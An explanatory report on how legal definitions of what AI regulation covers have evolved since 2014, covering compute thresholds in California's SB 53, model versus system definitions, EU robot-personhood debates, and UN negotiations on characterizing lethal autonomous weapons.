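# How the legal definition of what AI regulation covers has changed since 2014

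## What a legal definition of AI does

A legal definition of artificial intelligence (AI) is the wording in a statute, regulation or official guideline that specifies what its rules apply to. No single definition is generally accepted. Since 2014, lawmakers and their advisers, mainly in the European Union, the United States and China, have written rules or proposals for robots, machines that act without a human operator, AI systems, automated decisions about people, online services, general-purpose models, models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the companies that build them. Each choice determined which activities came under supervision.

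A law's scope is the set of things, people and situations to which it applies. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) divides scope into what a law regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and from when. Schuett also distinguishes sentences that state the scope ("this regulation applies to AI systems") from sentences that define a term ("AI system means ..."). Changing either can bring a company under the law or remove it from the law's scope.

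The definitions in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, determine which developers it covers. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its strictest rules apply only to developers with revenue of $500 million or more. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

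California's SB 53 would treat three imaginary developers differently. Firm A has used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model and earns $2 billion a year. It must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, and a transparency report for each model it releases. It must also send a state agency any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, by default every three months, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Firm B has trained an equally large model but earns $50 million a year. It must publish a high-level transparency report, according to a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Firm C stopped training at 9 × 10^25 operations, so it has no obligations under SB 53, whatever its model can do, and the state may never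 learn about the model.

That matters more than usual here because SB 53's main purpose is to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. If a new kind of danger appears first at a firm like C, the evidence will not cover it.

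Some legal definitions of AI impose no duties on anyone in particular. The first definition of AI in US federal law, in a 2018 defence act, gave the Defense Department a shared vocabulary and helped to justify its spending. It consists of five alternative formulations, and Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook on AI definitions, judge that its drafters chose comprehensiveness over precision. Excess breadth does little harm when no company has to comply. But the handbook also found that drafters often copy whole definitions into laws with quite different aims, and that they adopt the 2018 wording unchanged more often than any other. That wording can be far too broad for a law that imposes fines.

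### Object, trigger and harm

Arguments about how to define AI often merge three separate issues. The *object* is what the law names, such as a robot, a system, a model or a company. The *trigger* is the fact that makes duties apply, such as a particular use, a capability, an amount of training compute or a level of revenue. The *harm* is the damage that lawmakers want to prevent.

Laws with the same definition of AI can still differ greatly in what they regulate. Kaminski's *Defining "AI"*, a set of slides for a Colorado task force, compares the EU's AI Act with Colorado's AI Act, both of 2024. Their definitions of an AI system are nearly identical, and both follow the wording of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which describes a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. That definition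 alone covers both a spam filter and a program that ranks job applicants. The two programs differ in whether they trigger each law's main duties for systems. The EU act attaches these duties to a list of high-risk uses, and the Colorado act attached them to "consequential" decisions about people. Kaminski concludes that lawmakers tend to define AI broadly and narrow the law's reach through other provisions. Adams and colleagues likewise find that companion terms such as "high-risk system" and "deployer" often determine who is covered.

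A law's triggers can also change while the object it regulates stays the same. While SB 53 was still a bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue test of $100 million to the existing compute test, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The enacted law sets the revenue threshold at $500 million. These changes did not reflect a new view of which models were dangerous. The EU's Digital Services Act already used a similar test outside AI, classing online platforms as very large only if they have at least 45 million users a month.

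The harm a law aims to prevent strongly affects which trigger makes sense. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data it set the threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. A model of DNA or proteins can plausibly raise biological dangers at a far smaller size than a general chatbot.

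Keeping the three separate also shows that some complaints are misdirected. Maldonado points out that frontier-model laws address mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, while laws that regulate how people use a system address discrimination and surveillance. Someone who objects that SB 53 does nothing about biased hiring software is objecting to the choice of harms it covers, and changing the compute threshold would not answer that objection.

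### Too wide, too narrow, and other tests

A definition is *over-inclusive* if it covers things the law has no reason to regulate, and *under-inclusive* if it misses things the law does have reason to regulate. Schuett's example of an over-inclusive definition is AI as anything able to achieve goals in the world, which covers programs that play board games. The same definition is also under-inclusive, because it leaves out a self-driving car that fails to achieve its goals because it cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, which is the car most in need of regulation. Making a definition longer or shorter will therefore not necessarily fix it, since it can have both problems at once.

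A definition is too wide or too narrow for a particular purpose, so people who disagree about the harm will also disagree about the fault. The two faults also affect different people. Maldonado describes over-inclusion as a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, whereas under-inclusion leaves risky systems outside the rules meant for them. Companies notice the tax at once and lobby about it, while the people exposed by a gap usually learn of it after an accident.

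Schuett adds four more tests, and traces each to its source in law:

- *Precision.* It must be possible to tell clearly whether a given case falls inside.
- *Understandability.* People without expert knowledge should, at least in principle, be able to apply the definition.
- *Practicability.* Checking should take little effort and use information that is normally to hand.
- *Flexibility.* The definition should survive technical progress.

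Principles that rank above ordinary legislation require legal definitions to be precise and understandable. In EU law, the principle is legal certainty. In the United States, it is due process, which the Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". Practicability and flexibility are good legislative practice, but no such principle requires them. A court may therefore strike down a hopelessly vague definition, but a definition that new technology has made outdated normally remains in force until it is amended.

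It is hard for one definition to pass all of these tests. Definitions that compare machines with human intelligence have lasted for decades, so they are flexible, but they are vague because experts dispute what human intelligence is. A definition built on the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, would require courts to stage the conversation in every case. Definitions that name a technique, such as supervised learning (training on labelled examples), are precise and easy to check. Schuett marks their flexibility as "unknown" because developers may no longer use the technique in ten years. A numerical threshold such as 10^26 operations has much the same strengths and weaknesses. Schuett concedes that these grades are subjective, but precision and flexibility would still conflict if the exact grades were different.

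Schuett argues that courts can't be left to settle the meaning of "AI" as they do with other imprecise words in statutes, because vagueness comes in degrees and "AI" is among the vaguest terms. Leaving it undefined would only pass the problem to judges. This argument seems strongest for duties that apply before anything has gone wrong, since a company deciding whether it must test a product next month cannot wait for a judgment.

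Drafters have two common ways to define what an AI law covers. Schuett, who would rather keep the term "AI" out of scope provisions, recommends combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that rely on supervised learning. Each added element excludes cases the law does not need to cover, but may also exclude cases it should. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) recommend a layered design in which the statute sets the outer boundary and leaves finer classes to regulations or guidance, which officials can rewrite more easily. They also want every element of a definition to correspond to something an inspector could observe or find in a document.

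### Models, systems and training compute

An *AI model* is the trained component. In today's AI, it consists of a network architecture and its parameters, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. An *AI system* is one or more models together with whatever makes them usable, which Sun and colleagues list as an interface for inputs and outputs and the configuration that connects the parts. In early 2023, ChatGPT was a system and GPT-3.5 was the model inside it. A company's standing instructions to a chatbot and any database the chatbot consults belong to the system, because neither consists of trained parameters.

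The distinction between models and systems determines who has which legal duties. Many companies can build products on one model, so duties on models fall on a few large developers, while duties on systems fall on many more companies. Sexton (2026) warns in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that model-level rules will not cover products such as OpenAI's Codex, which connect a model to software tools and let it operate a computer. Rules on products, however, may come too late for a model that its developer uses only in-house. Legal texts addressed models later and less thoroughly than systems. Sun and colleagues reviewed regulatory and academic texts and counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models. The boundary between the two has already led to legal disputes.

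*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Specialists count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Like the distance on a car's odometer, it is a total and does not measure speed. The number 10^26 is a one followed by twenty-six zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the top speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 30,000 such chips running at full speed would need about 39 days. Training compute excludes the operations that computers perform each time someone uses the finished model.

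### The positions since 2014

Several of these positions are in force together, since the laws behind them did not replace one another. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt uses a chatbot-based program to decide on loans. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the automated decision, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system covers the program. The company that trained the underlying model has its own duties under the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. If that company is also a large frontier developer under Californian law, it files reports in California too.

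One of the most recent US proposals would also regulate AI research itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE draft would extend regulation to research by also allowing limits on how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

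The table dates each position by an early or influential text, and gives that text's standing in December 2026.

| Year | Object named | Text and standing | Trigger | Harm in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Robots | Guidelines of the EU-funded RoboLaw project; never binding | Type of robot, such as a driverless car or surgical robot | Injury, unclear liability, loss of rights |
| 2014 | Autonomous machines | SAE J3016 levels of driving automation; industry standard that US and EU policy makers have adopted | How much of the driving the human still does | Road accidents |
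| 2018 | Automated decisions | GDPR, Article 22; in force | Legal or similarly significant effect on a person | Unfair decisions without human review |
| 2019 | AI systems | OECD definition, later the basis of the EU AI Act (2024); act in force, duties phased in | Mainly listed high-risk uses | Damage to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| 2022 | Public-facing services | China's rules on recommendation algorithms, then on generative AI (2023); in force | Offering the service to the public in mainland China | Unlawful content, social disorder |
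| 2023 | Models above a compute line | US Executive Order 14110; revoked in January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data) | Threats to national security and public health |
| 2024 | General-purpose models | EU AI Act; duties apply since August 2025 | Placing the model on the EU market; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Systemic risk |
| 2025 | Companies that build frontier models | California's SB 53; in force, with similar laws enacted in New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 operations; strictest duties from $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk |
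| 2026 | Frontier models and the research behind them | FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, SAFE AI Act draft; none enacted | Release of an advanced model; in the SAFE draft also internal use and pace of development | Catastrophic risk, loss of human oversight |

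## Robots as the object of regulation

Between 2014 and 2018, many people who wanted new rules for intelligent machines thought the law should regulate robots, because robots can physically injure people. Software had mostly harmed people's finances, data or reputations, and American courts and legislators had shaped internet law on that assumption. But a machine that senses its surroundings and moves can break someone's leg because of how its code works. An EU-funded research project, some American law professors and the European Parliament all started from this concern, though they disagreed about what makes something a robot.

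### RoboLaw works without a definition

The RoboLaw project brought together experts in law, engineering and philosophy in 2012. The European Commission, the EU's executive, paid €1.4 million of the project's €1.9 million cost, according to Robohub's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014). Some of the early demand for robot law came from researchers and manufacturers who would have to obey it. They had asked for a legal framework, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, because they could not properly judge their own risks and duties without knowing how law and robotics interact.

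On 22 September 2014 the project published its "Guidelines on Regulating Robotics". The researchers declined to offer a single definition of a robot. People tend to picture something physical, autonomous and human-like, but many machines called robots lack one of these features. A surgeon steers the arms of a surgical robot throughout an operation, and a factory arm looks nothing like a person. The project instead examined driverless cars, surgical robots, robotic prostheses and care robots separately, asking how existing law applied to each and where it fell short. *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017), written by members of the project, later presented similar guidelines in a law journal.

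A case-by-case approach gives precise answers, since the insurance questions that a driverless car raises have little to do with the questions a prosthetic hand raises. But it is less flexible, because a new kind of machine belongs to no case until somebody studies it. The approach also makes the word "robot" almost unnecessary, because each set of rules would work just as well without it.

### Calo's three traits

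Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought that robots form a category of their own. Calo's model was cyberlaw, the field that developed because the internet raised problems for courts that earlier technology had not. A website can sell to buyers in every US state at once, for instance, so judges had to rethink which state's courts could hear a dispute. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) argued that robots have a different set of "essential qualities" from the internet's and would raise different legal problems.

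The first quality is *embodiment*. Robots combine "the promiscuity of information with the capacity to do physical harm", as Calo put it. Judges had restricted liability for purely economic losses from digital technology, and Congress had given online services immunity for many harmful things their users posted. These protections are much harder to defend when someone is physically injured.

The second, *emergence*, means that robots do useful and harmful things in ways nobody could anticipate. This strains negligence law, which generally depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the injury, and criminal law, which often depends on what the defendant intended. The third is *social valence*, the tendency of people to treat robots as social beings. Soldiers have put themselves in danger to save military robots. Calo suggested that this tendency could even affect guilt, because a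 court might have reason to treat an accidental injury to a bystander as intended if the attacker was aiming at a human-like robot, but not if he was aiming at a wall.

Calo expected robotics to advance mostly through solutions to known technical problems and lower costs, so his argument did not depend on science fiction.

Calo (2014) had made the practical proposal a year earlier, in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*. The paper opens with reports that Toyota cars had accelerated on their own. The US road safety agency found that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, but other experts suspected the software, and the government turned to NASA engineers for help. According to a summary on The IT Law Wiki, Calo tentatively concluded that robots, like radio and trains, create distinct but related problems that officials would do better to examine together, and that the country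 needed one body with expertise in robots.

Calo did not want this commission to be an enforcement agency. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* noted this but doubted that good intentions would hold. A vague remit does little harm if a commission only advises, and Calo's was broad. His examples of confusion among agencies included algorithmic stock trading alongside drones and driverless cars. Although he was the leading advocate of embodiment, he wanted the robot experts to look at trading programs, which have no physical form.

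### Balkin's reply

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, admired Calo's account of the problems but rejected its foundation. In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015) argued that no trait of a technology is essential, because what matters about a technology depends on how people use it, and those uses keep changing. Thirty years earlier, people might have said that the essential feature of a mobile phone was that it could make calls away from home. In 1991, they might have said that the internet essentially crossed borders freely and made people anonymous. By 1999, it was clear that governments could control much of its traffic and that the anonymity had been oversold.

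Balkin then challenged the traits, including embodiment. Computers have always had bodies too, he argued, and a falling laptop can break a toe. Calo's point must therefore be that a robot's programming can cause physical injury, but programming can also cause financial and emotional injury. Physical harm stands out to lawyers only because judges and Congress had already restricted liability for the other kinds. On this argument, embodiment reflects a gap in American law as much as a feature of robots.

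Emergence, the word Balkin preferred to "autonomy", looked like a stronger criterion, but it is not confined to machines with bodies. Automated trading, for example, can destabilise securities markets, which would be catastrophic without physically injuring anyone. Emergence also matters to lawyers only because they have no easy way to decide who pays for the harm. Social valence comes from the way a machine interacts with people rather than from its body, since toasters also have bodies and nobody bonds with them.

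In Balkin's view, the law still faced two problems. One was how to divide rights and duties among human beings when robots or AI programs produce benefits or cause injuries. The other was that people would substitute these machines for humans and animals, but only for some purposes and often opportunistically. Neither problem depends on distinguishing robots from AI, and Balkin expected that distinction to blur.

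Calo and Balkin disagree partly over the word "essential". Calo defined essential qualities as those that distinguish a technology from earlier ones, which is a weaker claim than the timeless one Balkin attacked, and Calo too saw a continuum between robots and AI. Their substantive disagreement is over whether these qualities will stay important for long enough to build institutions on them. Balkin has the stronger argument about harm, because the trading example shows that unpredictable code can do serious damage without a body. But an official can check whether a machine's code moves something heavy enough to hurt a person, and Balkin's essay gives legislators no comparable test. Its advice that a definition "depends on what our definition is for" is correct, but legislators would still have to draft the definition themselves.

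### Parliament defines a smart robot

The RoboLaw guidelines came out on 22 September 2014, and two days later the project presented them at a workshop of the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. The Parliament published the workshop's proceedings as *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (2014). In January 2015 the committee set up a working group on robotics and AI. Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, became the rapporteur, the member who writes a committee's text. She produced a draft on 31 May 2016.

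Parliament had no power to propose a law itself. Delvaux (2016), in *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, therefore asked the Commission to propose one, starting with a common definition of "smart autonomous robots". In the final text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the definition was to take account of five characteristics:

- The robot acquires autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and analyses those data.
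- It learns from experience and by interaction, though this criterion is optional.
- It has "at least a minor physical support".
- It adapts its behaviour and actions to its environment.
- It is not alive in the biological sense.

Members defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world, independently of external control. (Debates about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars were making autonomy a test in its own right.)

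A driverless car meets all of these criteria, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner. A factory arm that repeats one programmed movement does not, though it can kill a worker who steps into its path. A surgical robot under a surgeon's control and a remotely piloted drone also fall outside the criteria, although Parliament addressed each separately in the same resolution. If the reason for regulating robots was physical injury, the criteria are a poor way to identify the machines that cause it. They fit a narrower concern about machines that injure people in ways nobody could foresee.

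The requirement of physical support is the hardest to interpret. Every program runs on some hardware, so if that counts as "minor" support, the requirement excludes nothing. If support means a body that acts on the world, the requirement excludes a program that scores loan applicants, however much harm a wrong score does. The annex to the resolution adds to the confusion by referring to "the form of the robot's physical support", which seems to describe a way of classifying robots rather than a condition for being one.

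Amendments refined the wording of the definition but did not remove the requirement for a physical body. Daniel Buda, another committee member, specified that learning came "from experience and by interaction" and kept the physical support, according to Parltrack's *32 Amendments of Daniel BUDA related to 2015/2103(INL)*. Delvaux added the condition about biological life, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*. Other parts of the text changed far more between the draft and the vote.

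| Subject | Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Body | "Has a physical support" | "At least a minor physical support" |
| Standard of liability | Strict liability as the rule | Commission to assess strict liability against a risk management approach |
| Effect of greater autonomy | Less responsibility for other parties | More responsibility for the robot's trainer |
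| Electronic persons | Status with "specific rights and obligations" | Status "in the long run", with a duty to make good damage; no mention of rights |
| Jobs | Companies to disclose robot use; basic income to receive serious consideration | Commission to monitor job trends and study effects on social security |
| AI that surpasses humans | Possible within a few decades, with a possible threat to human control and survival | Possible in the long term; no mention of a threat |

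The committee approved the report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* (2017), and Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017. Official figures for the vote in Parliament conflict. Parliament's press release, which EU Reporter carried as *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU-wide liability rules* (2017), gives 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Parliament's online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. Despite the large majority, Delvaux was unhappy and blamed a "coalition of the right" for refusing an open debate, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*.

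### Electronic persons

The proposal that drew the most attention, a legal status for robots, was meant to fill a gap in liability law. A care robot might learn in one household to move faster, then knock over the person it looks after. Under the EU's product liability directive of 1985, the victim had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them. The manufacturer could argue that the robot worked properly when it left the factory and learned the dangerous habit later, and the owner could argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The European Parliament concluded that where a robot takes autonomous decisions, it might be impossible to identify anyone who has to pay under the traditional rules.

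Parliament asked the Commission to consider several remedies. Owners or producers might have to buy insurance, as car owners do, and a fund could pay where no insurance applied. Contributors to a fund might in return have limited liability. A registration number would link each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could find out who had contributed. The last remedy listed was a status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots.

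The model was presumably the company, which can own property, owe debts and be a defendant in court without being human. A robot with that status would owe the compensation itself. Delvaux's draft went some way towards giving it an income by allowing a robot's fund to receive payments for the robot's services and make investments. The resolution dropped that idea and stated that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. Parliament only asked the Commission to study the option of making robots persons, although people sometimes say it voted to do so.

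Opponents thought even this proposal went too far. In *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, the French law scholar Nathalie Nevejans had already dismissed legal personality for robots as an idea from science fiction. In April 2018 she was a leading organiser of an open letter to the Commission, in which more than 150 specialists in AI, robotics, law and ethics argued that the proposal overrated what even advanced robots could do. They also objected to basing a robot's status on existing legal forms. Robots with the status of natural persons would hold human rights. Companies and trusts both depend on humans, since people represent and direct a company and a trust has a human trustee.

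The objection about overrated abilities could weaken as machines improve, but the one about companies and trusts does not depend on the technology. A defender can reply that humans could run the robot's fund on its behalf, much as directors run a company. But the money would still come from the manufacturers and owners who would have paid for the compulsory insurance. The robot's legal personality would give the victim nothing that insurance and a fund would not, and would mainly give manufacturers a way to place the debt on somebody else.

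### What members saw through the robot

Treating robots as the object of regulation made some harms unusually visible. The European Parliament wanted a register of advanced robots where necessary, a "black box" in each to record its actions and the logic behind them, and access to source code for accident investigators. These measures would have let authorities establish what a machine was, what it did before an injury and who had to pay.

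Care robots raised the prospect of harms that liability law handles poorly. Members of the European Parliament warned that replacing human carers could dehumanise care, and that children, elderly people and people with disabilities might become emotionally attached to machines. Such attachment is an example of what Calo calls social valence. To address it, Parliament's model licence for designers required them to keep robots identifiable as robots. The licence did not cover the same attachment to a program on a screen.

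Treating robots as the object of regulation distorted the picture of automation's effect on jobs. Delvaux would have required companies to disclose how many smart robots they used, how much they saved in social security contributions by using robotics in place of staff, and what share of their revenue came from "robotics and artificial intelligence". A factory would have had welding machines to count, but an insurer that had replaced two hundred clerks with software could have reported no robots and no savings from robotics. The revenue figure might still have captured the insurer's software.

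The resolution does address software without a body. Members noted that machine learning raised problems of discrimination and due process, and that some machines could choose their counterparts and conclude contracts. They also wanted it always to be possible to give the reasons for any AI-assisted decision with a substantive impact on someone's life. That principle, which Delvaux had added by amendment, would cover a bank that refuses a loan based on a credit score. But the register, the insurance and the fund were all for robots, so they would not have applied to the bank.

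The focus on robots also limited what the resolution covered on surveillance. Parliament worried about robots that enter private spaces and send out personal data, and asked for clearer rules on the cameras they carry. Registering robots would not cover a police force that runs facial recognition on footage from fixed street cameras, or a website that uses a ranking program to select which job advertisements people see. The omission was partly excusable, because members could expect the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU had adopted in 2016, to deal with much of this. Still, as a plan for regulating AI, the robotics resolution would have missed most of the AI that companies were then using on people.

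### The Commission turns to artificial intelligence

Some members already wanted regulation to cover more than robots. In the plenary debate on 15 February 2017, Michał Boni, who spoke for the Civil Liberties Committee, called for the possibility "to register all artificial intelligence and have it monitored" (European Parliament, 2017). He also thought it was too early for strong regulation. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* reported that Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, called the report crucial in the same debate. The article also mentioned Sparc, an existing public-private partnership for robotics whose work included ethics and law.

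The Commission could refuse Parliament's request if it gave reasons, and it never proposed the directive on robotics. In a communication of 25 April 2018, "Artificial Intelligence for Europe", it described AI as systems that analyse their environment and act with some autonomy to achieve goals. Such systems could consist purely of software, like search engines and face recognition, or be built into hardware such as robots and drones. Robots were now one of several places where AI might be found. The open letter against personhood had appeared only weeks earlier, so it probably did little to cause this change. An expert group soon began work on a fuller definition.

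The liability gap remained after lawmakers stopped trying to close it by regulating robots. In 2024 the EU replaced its product liability directive with one that treats software as a product, whether or not it runs inside a machine. The new directive also lets courts consider what a product can learn after it is sold. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

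## Autonomy as the test: weapons, vehicles and software agents

The European Parliament's 2017 definition of a "smart robot" required both autonomy and some physical support. Other officials have dropped the physical requirement and ask only how far a machine acts without a person, whether it is a missile, a car or a program on a server. The danger is that nobody decides at the moment of harm, so nobody can stop it, and it may be hard to say afterwards who was responsible. Diplomats have spent more than a decade trying to make autonomy a legal test for weapons.

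### Weapons that select their own targets

In May 2014 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, held their first expert meeting on lethal autonomous weapons. After two more informal meetings, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group works by consensus, so any one state can block a text.

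The diplomats already had a definition to debate. In November 2012 the Pentagon had issued Directive 3000.09, which defined a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* calls this the most common definition. Under it, a weapon can be autonomous even if a person switches it on. Because of the word "can", a weapon with this ability counts as autonomous even when its crew is not using that ability.

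The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and removed the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. The deletion had no effect, because the directive defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) points out. The revised definition expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

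The definition is wide because the Pentagon limits the policy's reach through exemptions. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials, but the 2012 directive exempted supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Those weapons could not select humans as targets. The 2023 version also exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, if they fire only at equipment. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this change made an armed robot dog easier to develop.

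The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, but it explains the definition from the user's side. The weapon fires when its sensors match something in the surroundings to a general target profile, so the user does not choose the specific target and may not know where or when the strike will happen. The ICRC accepts that a mine is a rudimentary autonomous weapon.

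China took a very different approach in April 2018. Its delegation listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon, which *China's position on autonomous weapons* sets out:

- It carries a payload large enough to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control during the entire task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
- It learns by interacting with its environment and expands its own capabilities.

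Each of these features is a reasonable concern, but almost no weapon has all five. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not recall and that fired without regard to its target, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate weapons. Lawfare called the list very narrow and noted that it appeared a few days before the Chinese delegation called for a ban. A ban based on the list would have required China to give up almost nothing. In 2022 China reused much of the list to distinguish "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. In effect, the features now determined which autonomous weapons should be prohibited rather than which weapons counted as autonomous.

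Other military powers also tried to protect their existing weapons. The Russian Federation (2018) wanted the definition to exclude existing military systems with a high degree of automation, whatever those systems could do. The US delegation preferred not to negotiate a definition. Its *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) proposed identifying characteristics instead, and the group ended up with what it calls a "characterization".

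The practical differences are easiest to see with weapons that armed forces already have. The last column uses the wording the UN experts adopted in September 2026.

| Weapon | US directive | ICRC | China, 2018 | UN experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone whose pilot picks each target and fires | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Missile that homes in on a tank its crew has selected | Out; counts as semi-autonomous | Out | Out | Out |
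| Munition that circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it finds, such as Israel's Harpy | In | In | Out; it attacks only one type of target | In |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode against missiles and aircraft | In, as a supervised weapon | In | Out; the crew can switch it off | Probably in, but states may exclude it later |
| Anti-personnel mine with a pressure fuse | Out; the directive does not apply to mines | In, as a rudimentary case | Out; it cannot learn | Doubtful; a fuse hardly "identifies" anything |

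No weapon in the table meets China's definition. The mine comes closest, which is strange for a definition meant to deal with artificial intelligence, because mines are more than a century old. A mine arguably has every listed feature except the ability to learn.

### The wording of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a report whose paragraph 25 characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, with deadly results, without any action by a human operator. The full text appears in Aurel Sari's analysis for EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Automatic, unofficial transcripts of the final week show that much depended on a few words.

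India wanted to replace "can" with "designed to" in the definition. Ireland called that a loophole, and Mexico also feared it would exclude a whole range of weapons, according to a transcript published by the United Nations (2026). Under India's wording, a manufacturer could have described a gun's automatic mode as a backup and argued that the gun was designed for manual fire. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later stated for the record at the United Nations meeting that only a system's capabilities count, not its design purpose or primary function.

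The longest argument was over how much a person must decide in advance for a weapon to fall outside the characterization. The group's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), stated only that a weapon remained inside even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. The final version added an exception for attacks in which the people responsible determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". If an officer sees four trucks on a bridge and sends munitions against them, then on the chair's reading the officer has determined the group, and the munitions fall outside. If the officer instead orders the munitions to hit any military truck within ten kilometres, they fall inside, because the munitions themselves determine which trucks to attack.

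But a munition can wait two days before it strikes, and by then the four trucks might be carrying wounded soldiers and the officer's judgment would be out of date. Brazil raised this problem, and Ireland agreed that an operator's assessment degrades the longer a system operates. The chair proposed that the people planning an attack should also have to determine the moment of engagement. Czechia, by contrast, did not want the text to cover air defences and vehicle protection systems automatically, because these have to react to an incoming missile within seconds.

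States also disagreed about lethality. South Korea and several others wanted the main sentence to mention lethal force. Panama's delegate objected that a civilian might lose a limb in an attack and survive, and asked whether the weapon would then fall outside the definition. The compromise again depends on capability. It covers a weapon that can kill, even when its users only destroy equipment with it, but not a device that can only jam a radar. The Pentagon's definition is wider on this point because its directive also covers non-lethal force.

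Sari mainly criticizes the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that a part belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. The chair thought the new phrase meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network a sensor may send data to one missile today and another tomorrow. Read literally, the text could make that sensor part of an autonomous weapon just because it can contribute to an attack, and states might then have to review its legality as they would a weapon's.

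The characterization may still miss an important type of system, the AI that some armed forces use to recommend targets for people to approve. Israel has reportedly used such systems in Gaza, and SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies conflict and arms, concluded that an earlier draft would not cover them. The final wording does not seem to change that, because a person still intervenes. But somebody who approves a long list of targets in a hurry may contribute very little judgment, and a test based on human intervention works badly when the intervention is a formality.

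The ICRC no longer saw the definition as the main problem. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the characterization "workable and principled" and asked for stricter rules on the weapons it covers. The ICRC wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects may be military targets only while an army is using them. An army may use a civilian bus to carry troops in the morning and return it to passengers by the afternoon, and a weapon relying on the morning's information could kill those passengers.

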